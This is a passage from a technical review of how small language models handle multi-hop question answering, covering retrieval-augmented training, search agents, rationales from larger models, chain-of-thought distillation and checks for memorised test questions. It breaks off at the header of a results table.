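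Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because training a model on StrategyQA's own paragraphs gave much the same result. In *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering*, Liang, Khot and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 770-million-parameter UnifiedQA on 1,855 StrategyQA questions and varied the quality of the context by replacing some of the gold paragraphs with distractors. When they kept all the gold paragraphs instead of a fifth of them, accuracy rose from 63 to 66 per cent, which is within the noise. On yes/no questions from HotpotQA, the same change raised accuracy from 70.9 to 79.8 per cent.

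The StrategyQA model was less accurate with the question alone, so it did use its context. But it did almost as well with only distractors, and Liang and colleagues could not explain why it relied on them. Their best result, 72.5 per cent, came from a context with every annotator's gold paragraphs and no distractors, which no real search system could be expected to deliver.

Geva and colleagues had already seen a hint of this. Searching with the annotators' breakdown of each question found far more of the gold paragraphs than searching with the question itself, but the answering model was 62.0 per cent accurate with the better search and 63.6 per cent accurate with the worse one.

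A few of the questions that Liang and colleagues examined show what the paragraphs leave undone:

- One question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The paragraph on Caesar mentions his children in scattered places, so the model has to collect and count them. It also has to supply the assumption that a man with more children probably has more living descendants.
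- Another asks whether the average number of peas in a pod would be enough commas to write a billion. The text on peas says only "several". The text on a billion writes out the number, and the model has to count the commas.
- A third asks whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal would. The paragraphs describe frequency ranges and hearing in air, and the model has to boil this down to "dogs hear better on land".

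Given a note that dogs hear better on land than seals, the model no longer has to do that work. The 72.8 per cent therefore reflects both easier content and a more familiar form, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Either way, turning the text into a few plain statements is likely to help a small model more than finding better paragraphs for questions like these. Search quality matters much more for questions that ask for a name or a date. In Liang and colleagues' tests, F1 on such HotpotQA questions rose from about 30 to about 70 as the evidence became complete.

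### Recognising that the text has no answer

The correct answer to about a third of IIRC's test questions (414 of 1,301) is "no answer". Base+RATD scores 92.8 on these questions with the gold-style context and 2.6 with retrieved text. A program that answered "no answer" to every question would score about 32 on the whole dataset, more than Base+RATD's 25.5 with retrieved text.

The model's task is very different in the two contexts. In the gold-style version, a model can succeed by noticing that the random paragraphs are about something else. The search system looks for the most relevant paragraphs in Wikipedia. Hartill and colleagues found that these sometimes contain a real answer but more often only appear to.

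One question is which direction the Goulburn River flows to Sugarloaf Creek. In the retrieved text, the river flows north, then west, then north and west again, and a creek of that name is mentioned as a tributary. Base+RATD answered "north west". Another question is which albums ranked above one by Public Enemy in a *Rolling Stone* list. The text puts that album at number 48 and describes the top ten, including four entries by the Beatles. The model answered "the beatles", which is a band rather than an album, but a reader might well have tried to answer from the same text.

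RATD may have made this weakness worse. Many RATD contexts lack a piece of evidence, as do those in the "no answer" training tasks, but the correct output is the original answer instead of "no answer", so the model has no reliable way to tell which response is correct. On the training task built from HotpotQA, FEVER and HoVer, accuracy at recognising incomplete evidence fell from 83.5 per cent for Base to 76.9 for Base+RATD. Hartill and colleagues do not give Base's score on IIRC's unanswerable questions, so it isn't clear how much RATD contributed to the low score of 2.6.

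Fine-tuning on IIRC with retrieved text raised the score on unanswerable questions from 2.6 to 69.9, which accounts for about 21 of the 27 points that fine-tuning added overall. But the score fell from 48.9 to 44.8 on questions with a text span as the answer and from 68.2 to 57.6 on yes/no questions, presumably because the model now declined some questions it could have answered. It is doubtful that the model learned to detect missing evidence in general. It may have learned which kinds of question IIRC's annotators tended to mark as unanswerable, which would not help on another dataset.

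### Pleias-RAG: practice on three million synthetic searches

RATD reuses existing questions. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, generated new ones at a much larger scale to train Pleias-RAG, a pair of models with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters. They had a larger model write questions that could be answered from passages of openly licensed text. For each question, they then used keyword search to look for related passages among 100,000 others. This produced 3.1 million examples with up to ten sources each, totaling about 9.5 billion tokens.

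Early versions of the models learned unwanted behaviors from regularities in this data. When every example had the same number of sources, a model given fewer might invent the missing ones, so Langlais and colleagues varied the number. The passage each question was based on also tended to come first, so they shuffled the order of the sources in half of the examples.

Unlike Base and Base+RATD, the Pleias models write out an analysis before answering. They restate the question, judge whether it is answerable and pick out the useful sources, then answer with literal quotations from them. They learned to write this analysis from examples that a larger model wrote.

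Langlais and colleagues tested two Pleias models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Both did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA than every other model compared, including models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA they were comparable with the best models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. MuSiQue was harder for them. The 350-million-parameter Pleias model gave fully or partly correct answers to 407 of the 864 questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both got wrong.

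The training data came from the open collection, not the three test datasets, so the tests count as unseen by the Auckland definition. The collection includes Wikipedia, which all three tests draw on, but so does the training text of nearly every other model. Each test question came with 10 or 20 sources, including the evidence, so the tests measure how well a model reads the evidence among distractors, not how well it searches for sources.

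The grading is a bigger worry. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, and a version of the same model had written much of the training data. An appendix to the paper presents an example from the Italian version of HotpotQA as a success for the smaller model. The question is who first recorded "Act Naturally", the song that replaced another in the Beatles' film *Help!* The smaller model quoted a source that names Buck Owens, but wrongly answered "Lennon-McCartney". One case doesn't show how often the grader made mistakes, but it is a reason not to take small differences seriously.

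The models also have trouble when the sources don't contain the answer. About 5 per cent of the training examples pair a question with sources on an unrelated subject, and the correct response is to refuse. This resembles IIRC's gold-style contexts, where a change of subject reveals that the answer is missing. When the sources are relevant but incomplete, the models still tend to answer a different question. For example, when asked for the name of Magnus Carlsen's wife and given sources that discuss his life but don't mention her, the model summarises his biography.

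### Small models that run their own searches

In all these systems, a fixed program or a test dataset supplies the text. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Simply prompting small models to search doesn't work well, although searching should suit them because they store few facts. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did little better on multi-hop questions with a search tool than by answering directly.

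Part of the reason is that small models don't search enough. In *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 1.72 searches per HotpotQA question, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 3.02, although it knows far more. Training the small model to imitate the larger model's searches helped only modestly, partly because the larger model sometimes answers from memory, and a small model that learns to do the same has to guess. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only training examples in which the larger model had looked everything up.

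| F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, untrained | 19.4 | 26.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 billion, trained to always search | 47.0 | 47.4 | 22.7 |
| 1.7 billion, trained on ordinary examples | 47.9 | 44.1 | 25.4 |
| 1.7 billion, trained to always search | 57.6 | 58.5 | 29.2 |

The training questions came only from HotpotQA, so the other two datasets were unseen in this training. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the stricter examples added 4 to 14 points over ordinary ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter rows have no such comparison, so they show only the combined effect of learning to search at all and learning to search every time. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model skipped the search and answered from memory on the 5 per cent of queries where its confidence was highest, its score fell by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

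These agents rely on a much larger model. In every test, the 32-billion-parameter model read the retrieved documents and condensed them into one to three sentences, and the small model saw only this summary. This is much like giving Base the short StrategyQA notes instead of the paragraphs. Liu and colleagues also gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model the evidence gathered by the large model, and report that accuracy rose from 47.9 to 74.7 per cent. They conclude that search, rather than reasoning, is the main bottleneck. But the 74.7 comes from 926 questions that the large model had answered correctly, and the 47.9 matches the trained model's score on a different set of HotpotQA questions, so the true gain is probably smaller. The small model also failed on about a quarter of the 926 questions, even though the evidence was known to be sufficient.

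Reinforcement learning doesn't need a larger model to imitate. The agent attempts a question, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. But very small models hardly ever succeed at first. Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma (2025), in *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?*, found that this kind of training soon became unstable for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They therefore added a teacher, a 3-billion-parameter search agent. The small model first imitates the teacher's correct attempts, then trains on its own. A right answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer brings a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's behaviour and the teacher's, so wrong answers also provide a training signal. On several datasets, the small model outperformed its teacher.

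A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without a teacher. They trained it only on MuSiQue and tested it on MuSiQue and six other datasets. The average share of exactly correct answers rose from 9.2 per cent before training to 35.2 per cent in the best run.

How the program rewards a partly correct answer turned out to matter. The model makes five attempts at each question, and training uses how each one compares with the rest:

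advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) ÷ standard deviation of the five

Suppose the correct answer is "pound sterling", and the model's five attempts end in "British pound sterling", "pound", "euro", "Belfast" and no answer. If only exact matches count, all five get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is F1, they get 0.8, 0.67, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are then about 1.4 for the first attempt, 1.0 for the second and −0.8 for each of the other three, which pushes the model towards the first two answers.

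| Reward | Exactly correct, seven datasets (%) | Multi-hop attempts without a usable answer (%) | Correct among completed two-search attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, with a little credit for a well-formed wrong answer | 30.7 | 5.0 | 34.1 |
| F1 only | 30.5 | 12.7 | 37.8 |
| Exact match only | 27.1 | 22.8 | 38.6 |

The first column is the average of three runs at equal training length. Exact match came last in all three. Judging by the last two columns, this was because the model trained on exact match failed to finish far more often, either by running out of turns or by never giving an answer the program could read. When it did finish after two searches, it was right at least as often as the others. For a model this small, much of the benefit of better training comes from getting to an answer at all. Three runs are few, however, and Jayadas and colleagues chose the best version from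 each run by its score on the test questions, which inflates all the results.

The best run's scores ranged from 53.1 per cent on TriviaQA, where one fact is usually enough, to 16.1 per cent on MuSiQue, even though it was trained on MuSiQue. Jayadas and colleagues read failed attempts and found that the most common remaining problem, which none of the three rewards fixed, was that the model did not identify the linking fact, such as Belfast in the question about Giles.

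Making that link easier to find during training may help. *Search-GRT* (Kumar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with searches restricted to a few hundred documents close to the known evidence, then tested it with searches over all of Wikipedia. Across four multi-hop datasets, the model got an average of 29.7 per cent of answers exactly correct, against 20.6 per cent for the same kind of model trained with unrestricted search.

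This only appears to contradict RATD, which trains the model on results as messy as those it will meet later, because the two models learn differently. The Auckland model only has to read, and it gets a correct answer to learn from every time. An agent learns only from attempts that earn a reward, so some of its searches must succeed before it can learn. Three of Kumar and colleagues' four multi-hop datasets were not in the training data, and scores improved on all three. On MuSiQue, the share of questions answered exactly correctly rose from 8.2 to 14.2 per cent, which is still low.

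## Using explanations written by a larger model

The short notes that come with StrategyQA helped the Base model far more than Wikipedia paragraphs did, but people had to write those notes. A larger language model can write similar notes for any question. The small model can use these explanations as context when it answers, which requires running the larger model alongside it. The small model can also be trained on them, so that it learns to write explanations itself and can then work alone.

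### Rationales as context

Hartill, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Unseen Questions With Smaller Language Models Using Rationale Generation*, gave the Auckland models explanations from two larger models, BLOOM and StableVicuna. Each explanation, which they call a rationale, is one to three sentences of free text that support an answer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and needs about 200 gigabytes of graphics memory even when compressed. StableVicuna has 13 billion parameters and needs about 18 gigabytes, so it fits on one large consumer graphics card. It was also trained on more text than BLOOM, and then on conversations and human feedback.

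Hartill and colleagues prompt the larger model to give a truthful explanation followed by an answer, using worked examples that don't come from the test datasets. They then remove the answer and pass only the explanation to the small model.

Rationales can be wrong, and the small model has no independent way to check them. When asked whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal would, StableVicuna generated the rationale that people have bred dogs to respond to commands, whereas grey seals are wild. For the same question, BLOOM generated the false claim that grey seals are more closely related to dogs than to other seals.

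### A ranker for relevance and truth

Hartill and colleagues therefore trained a separate 335-million-parameter network, the Rationale Ranker. It reads a question together with a text and gives the text a score s between 0 and 1. The correct score is 1 if the text is true and contains all the evidence needed, and 0 otherwise. Training reduces this penalty:

penalty = −log s for a good text, and −log(1 − s) for a bad one

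A score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 if the text is good and 2.3 if it is bad, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The ranker learned from about 188,000 good texts and 491,000 bad ones. The good texts came from evidence that annotators had marked or written. Some bad texts had irrelevant sentences in place of the right ones. BLOOM wrote others in response to prompts for false explanations, such as one describing a talk show as a dessert restaurant floating in the upper atmosphere. Each training batch had to include a good and a bad text for the same question, because otherwise the ranker learned to classify every text as bad.

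The ranker identifies relevant texts well but is weak at identifying true ones. On new questions from its training datasets, it classified 92.3 per cent of texts correctly. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly, it picked the one true option out of four or five 30.0 per cent of the time, when guessing would get 20 to 25 per cent. The Auckland search system's paragraph reranker, which was trained only to assess relevance, scored 18.2 per cent.

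The ranker may also have learned to tell good rationales from bad partly by recognising machine-written text, because the good ones in its training data came from people and many of the bad ones came from BLOOM. That would not help in use, where every rationale it scores is machine-written.

### Four ways to combine a rationale with retrieved text

For each question, the system has a rationale and the text that the search system found. Hartill and colleagues compared four rules for combining them:

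- **Naïve concatenation** puts the rationale in front of the retrieved text and ignores the scores.
- **Max Score** keeps whichever text scores higher.
- **RationaleDefault** keeps the rationale unless the retrieved text scores above a threshold, in which case it keeps only the retrieved text.
- **EitherOrBoth** keeps every text that scores above a threshold. If neither does, it keeps both, because small models do badly with no context at all.

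Suppose the ranker scores the rationale about dogs and seals 0.60 and the retrieved paragraphs about their hearing 0.70. With a threshold of 0.9, neither text passes, so EitherOrBoth keeps both. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show the results for different scores. All the scores are invented.

| Rationale score | Retrieved text score | Max Score keeps | RationaleDefault keeps | EitherOrBoth keeps |
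|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | retrieved text | rationale | both |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | rationale | rationale | rationale |
| 0.20 | 0.97 | retrieved text | retrieved text | retrieved text |
| 0.93 | 0.96 | retrieved text | retrieved text | both |

Hartill and colleagues tried eight thresholds, from 0.0005 to 0.9, for each of the last two rules. Including Max Score, they tested 17 ways of using the ranker. For each answering model, they chose the way with the highest average score on the same datasets used for testing, so the results with ranking are somewhat inflated.

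The three answering models tested were all built on BART, and one of them, Base+RATD, already existed. The GR model was trained on the common tasks plus "gold rationales", which are short explanations assembled from human-marked evidence for five training datasets. GR+RATD was trained on the common tasks, the gold rationales and the RATD datasets. None of the three was trained on rationales written by a larger model.

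### What each source is good for

GR+RATD gave the best results with StableVicuna's rationales. The tests cover the five datasets other than DROP, scored by accuracy for StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA and by F1 for the rest.

| Context given to GR+RATD | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-DA | IIRC | MuSiQue | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text only | 57.3 | 65.0 | 35.6 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 41.0 |
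| Rationale only | 64.2 | 73.1 | 50.2 | 25.1 | 13.8 | 45.3 |
| Both, concatenated | 61.7 | 72.6 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 21.7 | 47.2 |
| Both, best general ranking rule | 61.7 | 72.7 | 52.1 | 27.3 | 22.0 | 47.2 |

Rationales help most with questions about everyday knowledge and school science. Encyclopedias rarely cover where someone can stand to watch a waterfall without getting wet, but a large model has been trained on many texts that assume such knowledge. Its rationales also state the relevant connection directly, as the StrategyQA notes do.

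MuSiQue questions depend on specific and often obscure facts. To write a useful rationale, StableVicuna has to recall every fact in the chain, whereas the search system only has to find them. The search system and the answering model had also trained on other MuSiQue questions, which gives retrieval an extra advantage on this dataset. On IIRC, the two sources perform about equally well. Hartill and colleagues suggest this is because each IIRC question comes with an opening paragraph, so many questions need only one more fact.

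Using both rationales and retrieved text raises the mean by 1.9 points over rationales alone, and MuSiQue accounts for 1.6 of those points. On StrategyQA, adding retrieved text lowers accuracy from 64.2 to 61.7 per cent. Supplying both is therefore mainly a safeguard for when the type of question isn't known in advance.

BLOOM's rationales were less useful than StableVicuna's, although BLOOM has 13 times as many parameters. With BLOOM's rationales alone, GR+RATD averaged 40.3, slightly below its score with retrieved text alone. Adding retrieved text raised the average to 43.7. BLOOM's weaker training is the most likely reason, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

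### Why ranking and RATD training do not add up

Ranking removes poor text before the small model reads it, while RATD training teaches the model to cope with poor text. Comparing GR with GR+RATD, with and without ranking, shows what each contributes to the mean score:

| | Concatenation, no ranking | Best general ranking rule |
|---|---|---|
| GR, without RATD training | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| GR+RATD | 47.2 | 47.2 |

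Ranking alone adds 2.8 points and RATD training alone adds 4.5. If the effects were independent, using both would give about 50, but the score stays at 47.2.

One reason is that a model that can already ignore irrelevant text gains little when that text is removed. Another is that ranking hardly changed the input to GR+RATD. The best rule for that model, EitherOrBoth with a threshold of 0.9, kept both texts for 81 per cent of questions, averaged across the datasets. On StrategyQA, it kept both for 94 per cent and the rationale alone for under 4 per cent, even though the rationale alone would have given a better score. This would be expected if the ranker gives lower scores to machine-written text.

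Choosing the best rule separately for each dataset raises the mean only to 48.1. Hartill and colleagues don't count this as a usable method, because a real system wouldn't know which dataset a question resembles. The small gain suggests that recognising the type of question would not help much with these rules, though choosing well for each question might help more.

### The same rationale, two readers

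StableVicuna answers each question right after writing its rationale. GR+RATD can answer from the same rationale, so the two models' answers can be compared directly.

| | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-DA | IIRC | MuSiQue | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR+RATD, reading StableVicuna's rationale | 64.2 | 73.1 | 50.2 | 25.1 | 13.8 | 45.3 |
| StableVicuna, after writing the rationale | 61.7 | 67.7 | 45.8 | 20.8 | 12.6 | 41.7 |
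| StableVicuna, answer only | 56.2 | 70.8 | 56.8 | 19.8 | 9.3 | 42.6 |
| BLOOM, after writing a rationale | 57.1 | 54.9 | 50.5 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 38.2 |
| BLOOM, answer only | 58.1 | 47.5 | 58.7 | 17.3 | 9.4 | 38.2 |

The small model does better on all five datasets, and the difference between 45.3 and 41.7 is statistically significant. Given a short explanation, it can produce the answer at least as well as a model about 30 times its size. This suggests that much of its weakness is in producing the explanation, which requires knowing the facts and seeing which ones matter.

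It does not show that the small model reasons as well as StableVicuna. The worked examples in the prompt often include the conclusion before the answer. One gives the areas of a 5 by 8 pool of bricks and an 8 by 5 pool of pillows, then ends with the conclusion that the pools are the same size. If StableVicuna follows this pattern, it has already done the reasoning, and the small model only has to turn the conclusion into an answer such as "no". Removing the concluding sentence from each rationale would make the test stricter.

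Part of the lead may also come from the form of the answers. The small model was trained extensively to write short answers in the style these datasets use, while StableVicuna was given only a few examples. When StableVicuna gave no separate answer, Hartill and colleagues scored its entire rationale as the answer, which would usually earn a low F1 even if the rationale contained the right words.

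ARC-DA is the exception to the small model's lead. The small model, GR+RATD, scores 50.2 there and beats StableVicuna when both use the rationale. But StableVicuna scores 56.8 and BLOOM 58.7 when they answer without explaining first, and BLOOM still beats the small model by 0.3 points after writing its own rationale. Writing an explanation lowered StableVicuna's score on these questions by 11 points. Averaged over the five datasets, the small model leads StableVicuna's direct answers by 2.7 points, which is not statistically significant.

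More recent evidence shows that supplying the right facts is not always enough. *SupportChain* (2026) examines a 9-billion-parameter model that answers MuSiQue questions one hop at a time. In 33.2 per cent of the questions, the search found the right passage for the first hop that failed, but the model drew the wrong answer from it. The passage was missing in only 5.2 per cent. A good rationale makes this step easier by stating the relevant fact, so the model does not have to find it in a passage. Even a model 20 times the size of GR+RATD can have trouble doing that.

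Anyone with enough memory to run StableVicuna could also have it answer the questions itself. The small model then supplements the larger one instead of replacing it. It needs little extra computation and, together with retrieved text, raises the mean from 42.6 to 47.2.

### Explanations as training data

Training on explanations removes the need for a large model at the time of answering. The method, chain-of-thought distillation, takes its name from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, noted that such prompting lowered the accuracy of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They therefore trained smaller models on steps that a larger one had written:

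1. A large model, the teacher, receives a training question, the correct answer and eight worked examples, and writes an explanation.
2. The researchers discard explanations that lead to a wrong answer.
3. The small model, the student, trains to write the explanation and then the answer when it sees only the question.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showing the teacher model the correct answer raised the share of usable explanations from 60 to 79 per cent. Magister and colleagues checked a sample and found that the teacher was mostly adding missing steps or correcting wrong ones, not just attaching the right answer to a bad explanation.

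An 11-billion-parameter T5 solved 8.1 per cent of the GSM8K test problems after training on answers alone and 22.0 per cent after training on explanations written by PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. Correcting its arithmetic with a calculator raised this to 38.2 per cent. A 220-million-parameter T5 trained on explanations matched the 11-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone, but both solved only about 8 per cent of the problems.

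On StrategyQA, the teachers' explanations did not help. The same T5 scored 68.1 per cent after training on answers alone, 67.2 with PaLM's explanations and 63.8 with GPT-3's. Magister and colleagues describe a gain to 72.0 per cent as a success for their method, but their detailed results show that this score came from training on the explanations supplied with the dataset. The model trained on those explanations also had more examples to learn from, because the researchers had discarded about a fifth of the teachers' explanations.

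The difference between the two datasets is to be expected, because a mathematics problem contains the facts needed to solve it, so the student can learn a procedure. A StrategyQA explanation might state the melting point of one metal, which does not teach the student the melting points of others. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore combined distillation with outside knowledge in *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks*. Researchers have also divided the work between two small students, one that learns to generate the questions needed to find the facts and one that learns to reason from the results. Both approaches train the student to use facts and give it a source for them.

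### When small students learn little from strong teachers

Newer teachers write much longer explanations, in which they try several approaches, check their work and start again. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better teacher and a fuller explanation produce a better student in mathematics. They trained students of different sizes on solutions to the same set of problems, either long ones from a reasoning model or short ones from an ordinary model the same size as the reasoning model. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

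| Student | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The smallest student also scored higher with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one (20.4 versus 16.9). A 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one long solution for every four short ones, which was better than training on either kind alone. Li and colleagues did not report results with the mixture for students below 3 billion parameters.

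In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found that more examples solved the problem for larger students but not for the smallest. A 14-billion-parameter model fell from 50 to 45 per cent after training on 8,000 long solutions, but was well above its starting point after 16,000. Even after 220,000, the smallest students scored lower than before training, with Qwen2.5-0.5B falling from 14 to 11 per cent and Gemma-3-1B from 24 to 15.

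Luo and colleagues found that students copy the style of long reasoning before they learn its substance. After 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers containing phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", had risen from under 5 per cent to about 75 per cent. The answers also became much longer, which gives errors more chances to accumulate. If a student gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 10 steps correctly 82 per cent of the time but 60 steps only 30 per cent. Long solutions are meant to correct mistakes along the way, but the small students often repeated them when they tried again.

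These comparisons do not show whether the students benefited from a teacher at all. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated Li and colleagues' experiments and added each student's score before distillation. In most cases, distillation made the student worse, whichever teacher it learned from. Short solutions therefore often appeared better only because they lowered the student's score less than long ones did. The Qwen students had already been trained extensively in mathematics, unlike the T5 models of 2022, so they had less to gain.

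Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 puzzle-like tasks on which teachers scored at least 30 points higher than students before any distillation. Distillation helped on most of these tasks. Smaller students still sometimes learned more from the weaker teacher, but when one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better. This was mainly because a better teacher solves more problems and so supplies more correct examples. Most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both groups of students the same problems. Li and colleagues had already removed this advantage by keeping only problems that both teachers solved.

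The newest results for very small students are also discouraging. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on mathematics. They made 18 teachers from three pairs of models, blending the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model in six proportions for each pair. In 41 of the 54 combinations of student and teacher, the student scored lower than before training. Even with the purely short-answer teachers, the student did worse in six of nine combinations.

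Kim and colleagues also found that between 47 and 72 per cent of the weight changes, by one measure, were tied to the long, hesitant style. Removing those changes gave short, complete solutions, but no such edit made the students more accurate on average than before training, so the copied style is not the only problem.

One response is to match explanations to the student model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes showing the student part of a teacher's correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest. If the student rarely succeeds, the solution may be of little use to it, even though it is correct. This measures how well a particular solution suits a particular student, which model size alone cannot predict.

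Almost all of these failures concern mathematics, where the student has to produce every step itself, so they may not apply to questions that come with a text. The 350-million-parameter Pleias-RAG model learned from a larger model's written analyses and did well on multi-hop questions, but its analyses could refer to facts in the supplied sources. No experiment here compares long and short explanations for a model of that size reading a text, so it is unclear how much explanation such a student can use.

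## Checking whether answers are reasoned or memorised

A correct answer to an unseen question is evidence of reasoning only if the model could not have remembered the answer. Keeping a whole dataset out of training doesn't guarantee this, because other datasets used in training may contain similar questions. For example, DROP and SQuAD contain closely matching questions about households.

### What BART remembers

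BART relies heavily on memory when it has no text to read. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, three collections of factual questions. No collection has identical questions in its training and test portions, but 58 to 72 per cent of the test answers were also training answers, and 28 to 34 per cent of the test questions reworded a training question. For example, one test question asks who "plays" Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie*, while the training question asks who "does" it. Of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

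Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned BART on the questions and answers alone, then compared it with RAG, a system that gives BART retrieved text. The scores are the percentage of Natural Questions answers that were exactly right.

| Type of test question | BART without text | BART with retrieved text (RAG) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a training question | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| New question, answer seen in training | 10.2 | 34.9 |
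| New question, new answer | 0.8 | 24.8 |
| All | 26.5 | 44.5 |

A program that found the most similar training question and copied its answer scored 26.7, slightly more than BART did without a text to read. The questions whose answers were not in the training data may also be harder for other reasons, since common answers such as countries are rarer among them. But RAG, which gives BART text to read, got a quarter of them right, so BART can produce answers it never trained on when it has a text. Most of these questions need a single fact, though, and compositional questions require more than finding an answer in a text.

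### Why matching words misses duplicates

OpenAI looked for leaked test questions in GPT-3's training data by searching for runs of 13 matching words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for runs of eight. Such searches find copies but miss most paraphrases.

Hartill and colleagues give an example from QASC, a set of science questions that they held out for their companion study on memorisation. The test question is "What is a tool for indicating air pressure?" and a training question is "Which weather instrument measures air pressure?" The answer to both is "barometer". The longest run of words they share is "air pressure", so a search for runs of eight identical words would not find the match.

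Words scattered through a passage can also trigger a remembered answer. Suppose a model learns to answer "Colts" when asked whether the Vikings or the Colts had more field goals. It might later answer "Colts" when asked who was winning after the first quarter, just because the new passage mentions the Colts and a score.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much contamination the usual searches miss in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for pairs in which a training example differs in wording from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. No single published method removed more than 6.5 per cent of these pairs. All the methods together removed 11 per cent of the pairs for competitive programming problems and 0.6 per cent for short Python exercises. The methods may work better on ordinary questions, because two programs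 can do the same thing with very different text.

### Scoring how similar two questions are

Hartill and colleagues compare meanings instead. They turn each text into a vector, as the search system does, and calculate the cosine similarity of two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. For each pair of test and training examples, they calculate:

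similarity = 100 × (cosine of the two questions + cosine of the two answers) ÷ 2

The question part includes any passage or answer options. The barometer pair scores 95.1. Its answers are identical, so their cosine is 1 and the cosine of the questions must be about 0.90.

Here is a pair with invented numbers. A test question asks which of two buildings opened first, and the answer is "City Gallery". The most similar training question asks which museum has more visitors, and the answer is "National Museum". If the cosine is 0.46 for the questions and 0.70 for the answers, the score is:

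100 × (0.46 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 58

Hartill and colleagues count a test question as unlikely to be memorisable if it passes two filters:

1. Its similarity to every training example is below 60.
2. Its answer shares no word with the answer to the most similar training example.

The invented question passes both filters. If the training answer had been "National Gallery", the shared word would have ruled the question out even at the same score. The second filter removed a real DROP question whose answer is "Pacific islander". Its nearest training question, about where the coconut palms on St Barts came from, has the answer "the Pacific islands". That pair scored 59.99, just under the threshold.

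To set the threshold, the researchers tried increasing values and read the ten most similar pairs for each dataset at each value. They settled on 60 because they found no memorisable pairs below it and enough questions remained. They then found that the lowest-scoring pair they considered memorisable scored well above 60. The choice depends on their judgment, but it seems cautious. Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60 to 85 per cent of pairs with a cosine above 0.8 were true duplicates, although they used a different network and programming tasks.

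The formula is very strict when two answers are identical, because the score then stays under 60 only if the cosine similarity of the questions is below 0.2. Answers such as 1, 2 and 5 are common throughout the training data, so the filters would have removed far more questions with numeric answers than others. To avoid this bias, Hartill and colleagues left out every DROP question with a numeric answer. After they also removed duplicates, 3,277 questions remained, of which 867 passed the first filter and 652 passed both.

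### Adding training data and testing on the same questions

Hartill and colleagues compare two models on the same questions. Comparing one model's score on memorisable questions with its score on the rest would be simpler, but one group may be harder than the other. Both models start from BART and train on the UnifiedQA datasets. The second also trains on GenBERT's two generated datasets, one of arithmetic expressions and one of short stories. If the second model does better on questions that resemble nothing in any of these datasets, it can't simply be repeating answers from the added data.

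The researchers expected the extra data to help with DROP and with ROPES, a reading dataset whose questions often ask which of two situations has more or less of something. One question asks whether Seattle, which has new wind and solar farms, will have more or less sulphur oxide in its air than St Louis, which has a new coal plant. They expected the data to make little difference to NewsQA (news articles), PIQA (everyday physical tasks), CommonsenseQA or QASC. DROP-CS contains DROP questions with small edits, many of which change the answer.

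The table gives average scores over the three trained copies of each model, on the questions that passed both filters.

| Dataset | Questions | Without numerical data | With numerical data | Relative change | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
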